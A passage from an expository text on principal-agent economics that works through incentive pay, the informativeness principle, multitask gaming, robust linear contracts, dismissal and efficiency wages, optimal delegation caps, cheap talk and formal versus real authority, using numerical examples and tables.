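to it. The agent raises its effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Another unit brings in *B* and costs *c*·*e*, so the agent chooses *e* = *B*/*c*. In this model, that equation is the incentive constraint.

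The principal expects to keep *e* − *A* − *B*·*e*. Adding the two parties' positions gives their joint surplus,

*S* = *e* − *c*·*e*²/2 − *r*·*B*²·*v*/2.

The fixed sum has dropped out because it only divides the surplus between them. The principal can set it just high enough for the agent to accept and then choose *B* to make the surplus as large as possible. Substituting *e* = *B*/*c* gives

*S* = *B*/*c* − *B*²/(2*c*) − *r*·*B*²·*v*/2.

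The surplus is largest where its slope, 1/*c* − *B*/*c* − *r*·*B*·*v*, equals zero. The best share is therefore

*B* = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·*v*).

With *c* = 1, *r* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, the best share is 0.5. The agent's effort is then 0.5, compared with 1 in the first best, and the joint surplus is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

| Agent's share *B* | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Cost of the risk | Joint surplus |
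|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Half of the missing 0.25 is the value of work the agent doesn't do, and the other half is the agent's discomfort at uncertain pay. The principal cannot reward effort without also rewarding luck, because it sees only their sum. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.75 increases effort by half but more than doubles the cost of the risk. At a share of 1, the agent works as hard as in the first best, but the cost of the risk cancels the entire gain.

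The best share rises if the agent minds risk less or the noise is smaller. At *r* = 0 it reaches 1, which amounts to selling the agent the project. A smaller *c* also raises it, because the burden of effort then grows more slowly and the agent responds more to a given share.

### Paying for evidence of effort

Since noise causes the loss, the principal should look for information that removes some of it. Holmström's 1979 paper showed that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the output already reveals. Steven Shavell reached the same result independently that year, and it is now called the informativeness principle. A signal is worthless if, once the principal knows the output, the chance of seeing the signal doesn't depend on how hard the agent worked.

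A signal used to set pay can be about something the agent has no influence over. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) explains that a manager's pay should usually depend on the share prices of other firms. If every firm in her industry gained 20 percent, her own firm's 20 percent gain was probably luck.

The gain from such a comparison can be calculated in the linear model. Suppose 0.4 of the noise variance of 0.5 comes from market conditions that affect a rival equally, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the agent's own luck. The rival's own luck also has a variance of 0.1. The principal can then subtract from the agent's output 0.8 times the amount by which the rival's output exceeds expectations. The principal doesn't subtract the full amount because part of it comes from the rival's own luck. This reduces the noise variance to 0.18, so the best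 share rises from 0.5 to about 0.74 and the joint surplus from 0.25 to about 0.37.

Holmström's 1979 paper gives another example, in which a repairman looks after some parts of a machine but not others and is paid according to how long the machine runs. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the fault was in a part outside his care. If his work keeps his own parts going for ten months on average, the best contract pays him the same when one of them fails after fifteen months as when an outside part fails after five.

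In insurance, extra information can be useless. If careful driving makes accidents less likely but has no effect on how bad they are, the insurer learns nothing more about the driver's care from the size of the damage. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible after any accident and pay the rest, however large the bill.

In the model, the principal already knows what the agent will do under the contract, even though these payments look like judgments of the agent's conduct. Pay must still depend on the evidence, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to work.

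Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, but he did not prove that the value is large. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) found that the gains from greater precision fall towards zero as the agency problem becomes weaker. Similarly, in the linear model, the comparison with the rival adds 0.12 to the surplus when *r* is 2, but only about 0.015 when *r* is 0.1. The paper suggests that such small gains could justify paying executives for luck, which critics often treat as proof of a bad contract.

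Comparisons can also change how agents treat one another and what they focus on. Holmström warns that colleagues whose pay depends on outperforming each other may stop cooperating, or may agree to put in less effort. He also advises against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because this would distort their investment decisions.

### When one duty is easier to measure than another

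The linear model predicts that the principal should pay the agent the full value of output whenever it can measure the agent's contribution exactly. Yet many employees whose output is easy to count receive a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model in which the agent has more than one task.

Suppose an agent is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divides this time between quantity, which the principal can measure, and quality, which it can't. The work is worth 10√(*hours on quantity* × *hours on quality*). Under a fixed wage, the agent doesn't care how the hours are divided, so it has no reason to refuse the split the principal asks for. If the principal asks for four hours on each, the work is worth 40.

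If the principal now adds even a tiny payment for quantity, the agent earns extra only for hours spent on quantity. The agent therefore spends all eight hours on it, and the work is worth nothing. A larger payment might persuade the agent to work ten hours, but the agent would spend all of those on quantity too. The fixed wage is best, even if the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal counts the quantity perfectly.

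This conclusion assumes that work done with no attention to quality is worthless, and that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom justify the second assumption by saying that people enjoy working up to a point. If the agent in the example would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would also produce nothing of value.

Often an extra unit of quantity displaces only some quality. Suppose it displaces half a unit of quality, and a unit of quantity is worth 1 to the principal. If a unit of quality is also worth 1, another unit of quantity adds a net 0.5, so the best payment for it is 0.5, even if quantity is measured perfectly. If a unit of quality is worth 2, the best payment is zero. If it is worth more than 2, the principal would do best to charge the agent for quantity. When doing one task makes the other easier, however, the principal should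 pay more for the measured task than it otherwise would.

Holmström and Milgrom apply their model to the argument over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Under the model, the answer depends on whether teaching basic skills takes effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or makes it easier to encourage them. Their other example is home renovation, where delays are common and disruptive, but contracts seldom reward finishing on time. Commercial building contracts often do, and they think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

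If the principal has some measure of quality, it can pay for both quality and quantity. But when the two compete for the same hours, the agent will attend to both only if they pay equally. Strong rewards for quality are risky when the measure is poor, so the principal has to keep the rewards for quantity low as well.

Sometimes the agent can increase the measured result without doing anything useful. In a version of the model that Holmström attributes to George Baker, measured output is the sum of real work and manipulation, but only real work benefits the principal. Suppose the cost to the agent of each activity is half the square of the amount done, and luck plays no part. An agent with a share *B* then does *B* of each, and the joint surplus is *B* − *B*². The best share is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25, as in the earlier example with risk. Weak incentives may therefore be best even for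 an agent who does not mind risk.

Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. As the sales targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. In section 1's terms, the bonuses turned effort that might have been merely unhelpful into harmful conduct.

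One remedy is to divide the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The employer can then use strong incentives for the first job without drawing attention away from the second. In schools, some teachers would concentrate on tested skills, and the pay of the others would not depend on test results.

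Another remedy is to let the agent own what the principal cannot measure. A salesperson produces current sales, which a firm can count, and customer goodwill, which it can't. An employee on a high commission would neglect the goodwill because it belongs to the firm. An independent representative owns the goodwill and might neglect current sales unless the commission on them is high. The model therefore predicts fixed wages for employees and high commissions for independent representatives, with employment more common when sales are hard to measure.

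Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found this pattern in the American electronics industry in the 1980s. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff was how difficult it found measuring each person's sales. Holmström and Milgrom also note that fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned branches typically received no explicit performance pay. The evidence fits the model, but it concerns only which contracts firms choose. Section 6 covers how performance pay affects conduct.

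### When the agent has options the principal does not know

The linear model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with output. Economists have found it hard to explain why a principal would choose such a simple contract. In 1975 James Mirrlees showed that, with normally distributed noise, a principal could get as close as it liked to the first best by paying a flat wage and imposing a severe penalty for extremely low output. Such output is far more likely if the agent has shirked, so a hard-working agent would almost never be penalized. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

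Holmström and Milgrom traced the problem to the agent's limited choices in the model. The agent chooses its effort once, while the principal can fine-tune the pay for every possible result. A real salesperson sees her sales build up over the month. If she has already reached the target for a bonus, or has no chance of reaching it, she can hold back sales until next month. A constant commission rate gives her no reason to do this, because the next sale always earns the same. In a 1987 paper, they proved that a linear contract is best when the agent can adjust its effort continuously and its attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth.

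In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) argues that this proof depends less on robustness than on every moment in the model being alike. In his own model, the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and has no idea how likely the others are. The principal therefore judges each contract by the least it could expect to earn, whatever the unknown actions are. Both parties are indifferent to risk, and the agent has limited liability.

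In Carroll's example, the principal pays the agent a third of the output and knows of one action that would give the agent 400 after costs. The agent will choose a different action only if it expects at least 400 from that too. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it can expect at least 800 without knowing what the agent will do.

These figures would fit an action that costs the agent 200 and always yields 1,800. Suppose the principal instead pays 600 for any output of 1,200 or more. The known action still earns the agent 400. But the agent may have another action that costs nothing and yields 1,200 seven times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The agent would switch to this action because it earns 420 on average, and the principal would also average only 420. With a one-third share, the new action would earn the agent an average of 280, so the agent would stay with the old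 one.

Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. The principal knows only that the agent will get at least a certain amount. With a fixed share, that amount also sets a minimum for the principal, while a contract with steps or curves allows actions that pay the agent well and the principal badly. If the known action yields *Y* on average and costs *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*Y*), which is a third in this example. A quarter would guarantee the principal 750, and a half would guarantee 700.

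The proof depends on limited liability, since otherwise the principal could sell the project to the agent. It also requires the unknown actions to be varied enough. Carroll points out that the model does not suit situations where the agent could benefit greatly from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output. The guarantee therefore covers unhelpful and wasteful choices, but not the most harmful ones.

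Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, revised part of Carroll's conclusion. Whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can do better by choosing at random between linear contracts. The agent sees which contract it has received before it acts. If the principal offers only one share, the worst case is the set of unknown actions that does the most harm under that share. Randomizing helps because no single set does the most harm under every share the principal might draw.

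Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, worked out the best way to randomise. They found that each contract the agent might receive should still be linear, and that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large. In the example above, the principal would draw the share at random from between 0 and about 43 percent, with higher shares somewhat more likely. This raises the guarantee from 800 to about 1,021.

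Randomising the share gives extra protection only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. If the worst set of options could depend on the share drawn, randomising would gain nothing and Carroll's result would stand. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite related models, including those of Antic and Georgiadis (2024) and Rosenthal (2025), in which the best single contract is not linear. The case for a fixed share is therefore strong under Carroll's assumptions but does not hold in every model.

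### Duties that no contract can describe

All these contracts work only if the parties can describe the result in advance. They can't do this for many duties. For example, nobody can list everything a head teacher should do over ten years.

Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 prize with Holmström, began working on this problem with colleagues in the 1980s. He argued that if a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it must specify who has the right to decide when they disagree. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes allocating decision rights as an alternative to performance pay. The party with the right to decide can bargain for a better deal later, so it has more reason to invest effort and money now.

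Suppose an inventor could spend 30 on improving a product in a way that nobody can describe beforehand. The improvement would add 50 to profits, but the product can be made only on a certain machine. If a manufacturer owns the machine, it can refuse to run it until the inventor agrees to share the gain. An even split would give her 25, less than the improvement would cost her. She foresees this and doesn't make the improvement, so the two miss out on a net gain of 20. If she owned the machine, she would keep the 50 and make the improvement.

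Ownership would also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to think of improvements. Under Hart's theory, control should therefore go to the party whose contributions not written into the contract matter most, even if that party knows less about production.

Control can also encourage the wrong efforts. In 1997 Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny considered a prison whose manager can look for ways to improve quality or to cut costs at the expense of quality. A contract cannot specify either. A manager employed by the government has little reason to do either, because the government cannot credibly promise a reward. A private contractor has more reason to do both, but its incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. The better arrangement depends on how much harm the cost-cutting would do.

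The parties can also agree to transfer control if results are poor. An entrepreneur who can divert her firm's profits cannot credibly promise investors a share of them, but she can promise a fixed repayment and offer the firm's assets as security. She makes the decisions as long as she pays, and the investors take over the assets if she doesn't. Venture capital contracts often work in a similar way, giving investors more decision rights as the firm's performance gets worse.

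## Keeping control: supervision, dismissal and limits on authority

A principal who cannot describe a duty well enough to pay for it can still keep some control over the agent. School governors, for example, can visit the school, dismiss the head teacher, and insist on approving any large purchase. But the threat of dismissal works only if the head has something to lose, and a spending limit will sometimes block a purchase the governors would have wanted.

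### When the threat of dismissal works

Suppose an agent can abuse its position for a gain of *g*, which it keeps whatever happens afterwards. The principal catches the abuse with probability *p* and then dismisses the agent. Let *R* be what the job is worth to the agent above its next best option, counting all the years it expects to stay. The abuse brings in *g* and costs *pR* on average, so an agent who is indifferent to risk stays honest if

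*pR* ≥ *g*.

With a gain of 10 and a 1 in 4 chance of discovery, the job must be worth at least 40 more than the alternative. Ignoring interest, a job that pays 5 a year more than the agent could earn elsewhere provides that extra 40 if the agent expects to keep it for eight years.

Here the principal only has to catch the abuse sometimes and be free to end the relationship. It doesn't need to measure the agent's output or convince a judge that the agent shirked. In exchange, it pays the agent a rent, as in the project example in section 1.

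The classic version of this argument, in Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), concerns police officers, auditors and other officials who might take bribes. In their model, as Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) presents it, an official who is caught loses both the bribe and the job. The official therefore keeps the gain only if not caught, so the condition is *R* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, and a job worth 30 more than the alternative is enough.

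Becker and Stigler suggested that the state could recover the rent by selling the job for that amount. The official would then earn no more over a career than in any other occupation, and the state could audit less often, since a larger *R* makes up for a smaller *p*. The table assumes a bribe of 10 and audits that cost 20 each.

| Chance of discovery | *R* needed if the agent keeps the gain | *R* needed if the agent loses the gain | Average cost of audits |
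|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 190 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.2 |

In theory, the state could deter bribery at almost no cost by auditing very few officials and charging a very high entry fee for the job. But Olken points out that once the state has collected the fee, it has an incentive to fire the official without cause and sell the job again. The optimal probability of detecting bribery is therefore above zero.

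Dismissal is a poor defence against a single large abuse. If the agent could take 1,000 and keep it even if caught, and the chance of discovery were 1 in 4, the job would have to be worth 4,000 more than the alternative to deter the theft. The threat also weakens as the agent nears retirement. In the last year of the job that pays 5 a year extra, the agent has only 5 left to lose, so even certain discovery would not deter a theft of 10.

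### Why losing a job hurts

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, argued that unemployment gives a job its extra value when every employer offers the same terms. If a worker who loses one job can immediately get an identical one, *R* is zero and everyone shirks. A single firm can prevent this by paying more than the others. If all firms do the same, the advantage disappears, but the higher wages make them hire fewer people. Unemployment then rises enough to make dismissal costly even though all firms pay the same.

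Their condition for honest work has the same form as *pR* ≥ *g*. The gain is the burden of effort *e* that a shirker avoids, and the chance of discovery is the rate *q* at which employers catch shirkers. From this they work out the lowest wage at which nobody shirks,

*w* = *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*s*/*u* + *r*),

where *z* is the unemployment benefit, *s* the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, *u* the unemployment rate and *r* the interest rate.

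For example, suppose workers regard effort as a burden worth 10 a year and there is no unemployment benefit. Employers take a year on average to catch a shirker, a fifth of workers leave each year for other reasons, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The wage needed to deter shirking is then 20.5 a year when unemployment is 20 percent, 30.5 when it is 10 percent and 50.5 when it is 5 percent. It rises because people who lose their jobs find new ones sooner, in about three months at 5 percent unemployment compared with about 15 months at 20 percent. If all employers caught shirkers twice as fast, the wage needed at 10 percent unemployment would fall from 30.5 to about 20.

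The unemployed in this model would work for less, but no firm would believe their promise not to shirk at that wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz also show that when output rises in proportion to the number of workers, firms supervise more than is efficient, because each firm overlooks how its own hiring makes dismissal less of a threat to other firms' workers.

In their model, Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are alike, so dismissal carries no stigma. They accept that this is their strongest assumption. They expect their mechanism to matter most in lower-paid, less skilled manual jobs, where employers pay less attention to a worker's history.

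### Bonds and reputation

A high wage is one way to give the agent something to lose. Another is a bond, a sum the agent forfeits if the principal catches it misbehaving. A dismissed agent may also lose reputation with other employers, have to move house, or find that skills it learned for the job are worth little elsewhere. All of these add to *R*. An agent who would forfeit a bond of 15 and lose 10 in reputation needs a job worth only 15 more than its next best option for *R* to reach the 40 in the first example.

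A principal could avoid paying a wage premium by requiring the worker to post a large enough bond. Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why firms seldom do this. Many workers can't afford the bond, especially when shirking is hard to detect and the bond therefore has to be large. The more fundamental reason, in their view, is that a firm holding a worker's bond can claim that the worker shirked and keep the money, and outsiders usually can't tell who is right.

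Wages that rise with seniority have the same weakness. Suppose a worker produces 50 a year and earns 40 for ten years, then 60 for the next ten. After ten years, the worker has in effect lent the firm 100 and has good reason not to get fired. But the firm can avoid repaying the 100 by dismissing the worker then and hiring a beginner.

The firm therefore also needs something to lose. If cheating a worker out of 100 costs it more than 100 in future recruitment, it will keep its side of the deal. Shapiro and Stiglitz doubt that reputation works this well in practice, since applicants often don't know a firm's record and cannot tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) argue more generally that, because no court enforces the understanding that good work will keep a job and bad work will end it, the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

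Reputation can also keep an agent honest, but only if losing it would seriously harm the agent. A surgeon whose patients can choose among many surgeons has a lot to lose from a scandal, while a casual labourer whose next employer never asks for references has almost nothing to lose.

### An honest disagreement about how much

The principal can also satisfy *pR* ≥ *g* by reducing *g*. A clerk who can approve payments of up to 10 needs a much less valuable job to stay honest than one who can approve payments of up to 1,000. Limits on authority also help in the many conflicts that involve no abuse the principal could catch. For example, a regional manager who always wants slightly more capacity than headquarters does may sincerely believe that she is right.

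Holmström introduced the standard model of this conflict in the 1970s. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe a principal who cannot make payments that depend on what happens, and so can only commit to a set of permitted decisions and let the agent choose among them.

The right action depends on a state *θ*, which only the agent observes and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal *θ*, and the agent wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. Each party loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wanted. In the manager's case, *θ* could measure how ready her local suppliers and crews are for expansion.

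If the principal decides without any information, its best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. If it gives the agent full authority, the action is always off by *b*, so the loss is *b*², which is only 0.010 when the bias is 0.1. The principal therefore does better by delegating to this slightly biased agent than by guessing, because its guess is right on average but often far off.

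If the bias *b* is 0.3, full delegation gives the principal a loss of 0.090, and the principal would do better to decide alone. The two options are equally good when *b* is about 0.29.

### Why the principal cannot simply ask

The principal could instead ask the agent about the state and then decide for itself. Economists call this cheap talk when messages cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked. If headquarters believed every report, a manager with a bias of 0.1 who saw a state of 0.4 would report 0.5. Headquarters would therefore learn to discount her reports.

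Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vague statements can be credible when precise ones cannot. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly report only whether the state is "low" (below 0.3) or "high". The principal responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An agent who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below 0.3 it prefers the low response, and above 0.3 it prefers the high one. The principal's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

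Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formula. When the agent can make *j* distinctions, with *j* at least 2, the principal loses

1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and once it reaches 1/4 the agent can say nothing useful. The second part of the formula is at least *b*² whenever there are two or more messages. Under full delegation the principal's expected loss is only *b*², so in this model delegation always beats informative advice. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) argues more generally that a principal often does better to give up the decision than to keep it and receive distorted advice.

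A neutral mediator can improve the advice slightly. Jain and Roy consider a mediator who hears the agent and recommends an action, which the principal may ignore. With a bias of 0.1, the best mediator reduces the principal's loss from 0.031 to 0.030. With a bias of 0.3, where direct advice is worthless, the loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

### The best cap

Full delegation gives the agent more freedom than the principal needs to give. An agent with an upward bias will sometimes choose an action above 0.9, and if the bias is 0.1 it does so in every state above 0.8. Suppose the principal lets it choose anything up to a maximum *m*. When *θ* is below *m* − *b*, the agent takes its favourite action and the principal loses *b*². When *θ* is higher, the agent takes *m*, and the principal loses (*m* − *θ*)². Adding up over all states gives an expected loss of

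*b*²(*m* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *m*)³]/3.

The slope of this with respect to *m* is *b*² − (1 − *m*)². It equals zero at

*m* = 1 − *b*,

and the loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.054, well below what the principal could achieve either by deciding alone or by delegating fully.

The result also makes intuitive sense, because the best cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this explanation for a wider class of models. A cap of 0.9 binds when the state is above 0.8, and the average of those states is 0.9. Raising the cap slightly would harm the principal in the states between 0.8 and 0.9 exactly as much as it would help in those between 0.9 and 1.

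| Bias | Principal decides alone | Best advice | Full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A cap makes little difference when the agent almost agrees with the principal. It is most useful for moderate biases, where the agent's knowledge is valuable but its judgement is too self-interested to follow in every case. At a bias of 0.5 or more, the best cap leaves the agent no discretion, so the principal might as well decide alone.

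Caps of this kind are common. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and the maximum tariffs agreed in trade deals.

### The promise not to interfere

A cap works only if the principal does not overrule the agent's choices below it. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the agent chooses 0.6. The principal can infer that the state is 0.5 and would like to change the action to 0.5. If the agent expected this, it would choose a higher action to begin with, and its choice would become cheap talk.

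Principals who can't bind themselves by law or company rules have to rely on their reputation. Alonso and Matouschek, in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who faces one agent after another and can commit only because she cares about future decisions. They find that when the bias is small, delegation up to a threshold is best for almost any distribution of states.

The figures above show that the principal finds it harder to keep its promise not to overrule an agent when the agent is more biased, which is also when the agent most needs restraining. At a bias of 0.1, overruling the agent once gains the principal 0.01, but if later agents respond by giving only vague advice, the principal loses about 0.022 on every decision after that. At a bias of 0.3, it gains 0.09 and loses only about 0.029 per later decision. To keep its word, it would have to give all future decisions together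 more than three times the weight of the current one.

The ability to commit also affects what other information the principal should gather. In Jain and Roy's model, headquarters can commission a public study of future demand before it consults the regional manager. If the study forecasts strong demand, she wants a larger expansion than headquarters does, so her account of local conditions becomes less believable. In their main example, her bias is about 0.025 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong. If headquarters can commit in advance to a cap, it reduces its expected loss by about 72 percent, and with the cap in place it does better without the study.

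### When the principal does not know the odds

The cap of 1 − *b* depends on every state being equally likely. Jia gives an example in which another rule does better than any cap. Suppose the principal's ideal action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent will choose 0.4 when it wants 0.5 and 0.9 when it wants 1, which is what the principal wants. The best cap is 0.9, but it lets the agent choose 0.5 in the lower state, so the principal loses 0.005 on average.

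This example is extreme, but Jia shows that the same problem arises with smoother distributions close to it. According to Ball and Gao, a cap is still the best limit on an informed agent with a constant bias, as long as high states do not become rare too quickly.

A principal entering a new market may have no idea how likely the different states are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a principal judges each rule by its loss in the worst possible state. The principal should then delegate fully if the agent's bias is at most 0.5 and otherwise not at all, and no fixed limit on the agent's choices does better. Any rule that lets the agent respond to the state exposes the principal to the full bias in at least one state.

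The principal can do better by choosing the limit at random. With a bias of 0.5, both extremes have a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose the principal instead fixes the action at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed action does well in low states and badly in high ones, while the range does the reverse, so the worst expected loss falls to about 0.19.

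He and colleagues show that the best random rule always permits one low default action and always forbids the actions just above it. Above that gap, it may also permit a range of actions with randomly chosen ends. They compare the rule to a dean's policy of letting a department make a standard salary offer, or a much higher one for an exceptional candidate, but nothing in between. At a bias of 0.5, their rule reduces the worst expected loss to about 0.17. At a bias of 0.1, the improvement on full delegation is too small to matter.

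Jia finds that if the principal knows nothing about the odds except the average state, and that average is high enough relative to the bias, the best rule is an ordinary cap set at a random level, which the agent learns before acting. As with the random shares in section 3, randomizing helps because no single set of circumstances is the worst for every cap. Jia concedes that legal limits are rarely set by lottery.

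The principal may also be unsure how biased the agent is. It could let agents choose between different terms of discretion, so that their choices reveal their preferences. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that this is not worthwhile if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which means roughly that large errors hurt it far more than small ones. In that case, the principal should give all agents the same cap.

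### When the agent still has to find out

In the models so far, the agent knows the state from the start. In practice, a manager has to study the suppliers, and a policy adviser has to read the research. Ball and Gao therefore model an agent who starts uninformed and chooses how hard to investigate. An agent with little say over the decision has little reason to investigate.

They find that the best set of permitted actions can exclude some in the middle. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.1 and its actions are capped at 0.9. An agent who hasn't investigated will choose 0.6, its best guess, and expect a loss of 0.083 by its own standards. If it knew the state, its expected loss would be only 0.003, so the information is worth 0.081 to it.

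Now suppose the principal also forbids every action between 0.4 and 0.8. The ignorant agent has to settle for 0.4 or 0.8, and expects to lose 0.123. The informed agent sometimes can't take its favourite action either, but it expects to lose only 0.008. Information is therefore worth 0.115 to the agent, 43 percent more than before this ban.

When the agent is informed, the hole raises the principal's loss from 0.0087 to 0.014. But suppose the agent had an even chance of learning the state without the hole, and that this chance rises in proportion to what the information is worth to the agent. The hole then raises the chance to about 71 percent, and the principal's overall expected loss falls from 0.051 to 0.037.

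This calculation assumes that the ignorant agent, who is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8, picks 0.4. That is as close to the principal's best guess of 0.5 as the 0.6 the agent would pick without the hole, so the principal can punish ignorance without getting a worse action. With an unbiased agent, a hole of the same width would run from 0.3 to 0.7 and push the action 0.2 away from the principal's best guess. Ball and Gao therefore find that a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to one who shares its aim exactly.

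### The right to overrule

A cap sets the limit of an agent's authority in advance. Many principals keep a broader power to step in whenever they disagree. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed the drawback of this power in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to belong to whoever has the information. A minister has formal authority over a department, but a civil servant who knows the file has real authority if the minister signs whatever arrives. Ball and Gao credit Aghion and Tirole with observing that discretion can encourage an agent to become informed.

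In a simple version of their argument, there are many possible projects and most are bad, so someone who knows nothing about them should choose none. The principal's favourite is worth 100 to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth 90 to the principal in one case and 40 in another. The agent gains only from its own favourite. It learns about the projects with probability 0.8 if it knows nobody will overrule it, and its effort falls in proportion to the chance of being overruled. The principal has its own probability *x* of learning about the projects.

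If the principal has the final say, it imposes its favourite whenever it knows the projects and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal. If the agent has the final say, the principal's favourite goes ahead only when the agent has found nothing. The table shows the principal's expected payoff before subtracting the cost of its own investigations.

| Chance that the principal knows the projects | Agent's favourite worth 90: principal has final say | Agent's favourite worth 90: agent has final say | Agent's favourite worth 40: principal has final say | Agent's favourite worth 40: agent has final say |
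|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 66 | 76 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 82 | 58 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 50 |

When the principal and agent nearly agree, a principal who keeps the final say does worse if it knows the projects a fifth of the time than if it never knows them. It gains 10 each time it replaces the agent's favourite project with its own. But because the agent expects to be overruled some of the time, it finds projects only 64 percent of the time instead of 80, and when it finds none, the principal usually has no project of its own to use.

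Let *P* be the value to the principal of its own favourite and *A* the value to it of the agent's. In this example, the right to overrule is worth keeping if

*P* − *A* ≥ (1 − *x*)*A*.

The left side is what the principal gains by overruling a proposal, and the right side is what it loses when neither the agent nor the principal knows of a project. If the agent's favourite project is worth less than half as much to the principal as the principal's own favourite, the right to overrule is always worth keeping. If it is worth 90 percent as much, the right is worth keeping only if the principal knows the projects at least 89 percent of the time.

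The condition assumes that fear of interference reduces the agent's effort. A branch manager learns a good deal about local customers just by doing the job, whether or not head office listens. The principal loses no initiative by overruling such an agent, and should do so whenever it knows better. The prospect of being overruled is much more likely to discourage a research scientist who has to spend two years on an idea before anyone can judge it.

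A principal who keeps formal authority can also leave the agent more real authority by having too much else to do. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and lenient rules among the things that have this effect. In the example with the 90, the expected return of a principal with the final say would rise from 66 to 72 if it became too busy to look into any projects. Announcing that it would never interfere might not achieve this, because the agent would know that a principal with time to investigate would still want to use what it found.

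## Choosing agents who share the aim, and trusting them

Bonuses, audits and caps are ways to manage an agent who disagrees with the principal. A principal who can choose among several agents may be able to reduce the disagreement by picking one whose aims are closer to their own, and then has less need for other measures.

### The ally principle

Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the rule that a principal should delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. According to *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, the rule holds in the standard model of how legislatures delegate.

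In section 4's model of biased agents, choosing an agent whose aims are closer to the principal's can reduce the loss more than a cap does. Halving the bias of an agent with full authority cuts the principal's loss to a quarter. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap reduces the loss only from 0.040 to 0.029, while replacing the agent with one whose bias is 0.1 reduces it to 0.010 without any cap.

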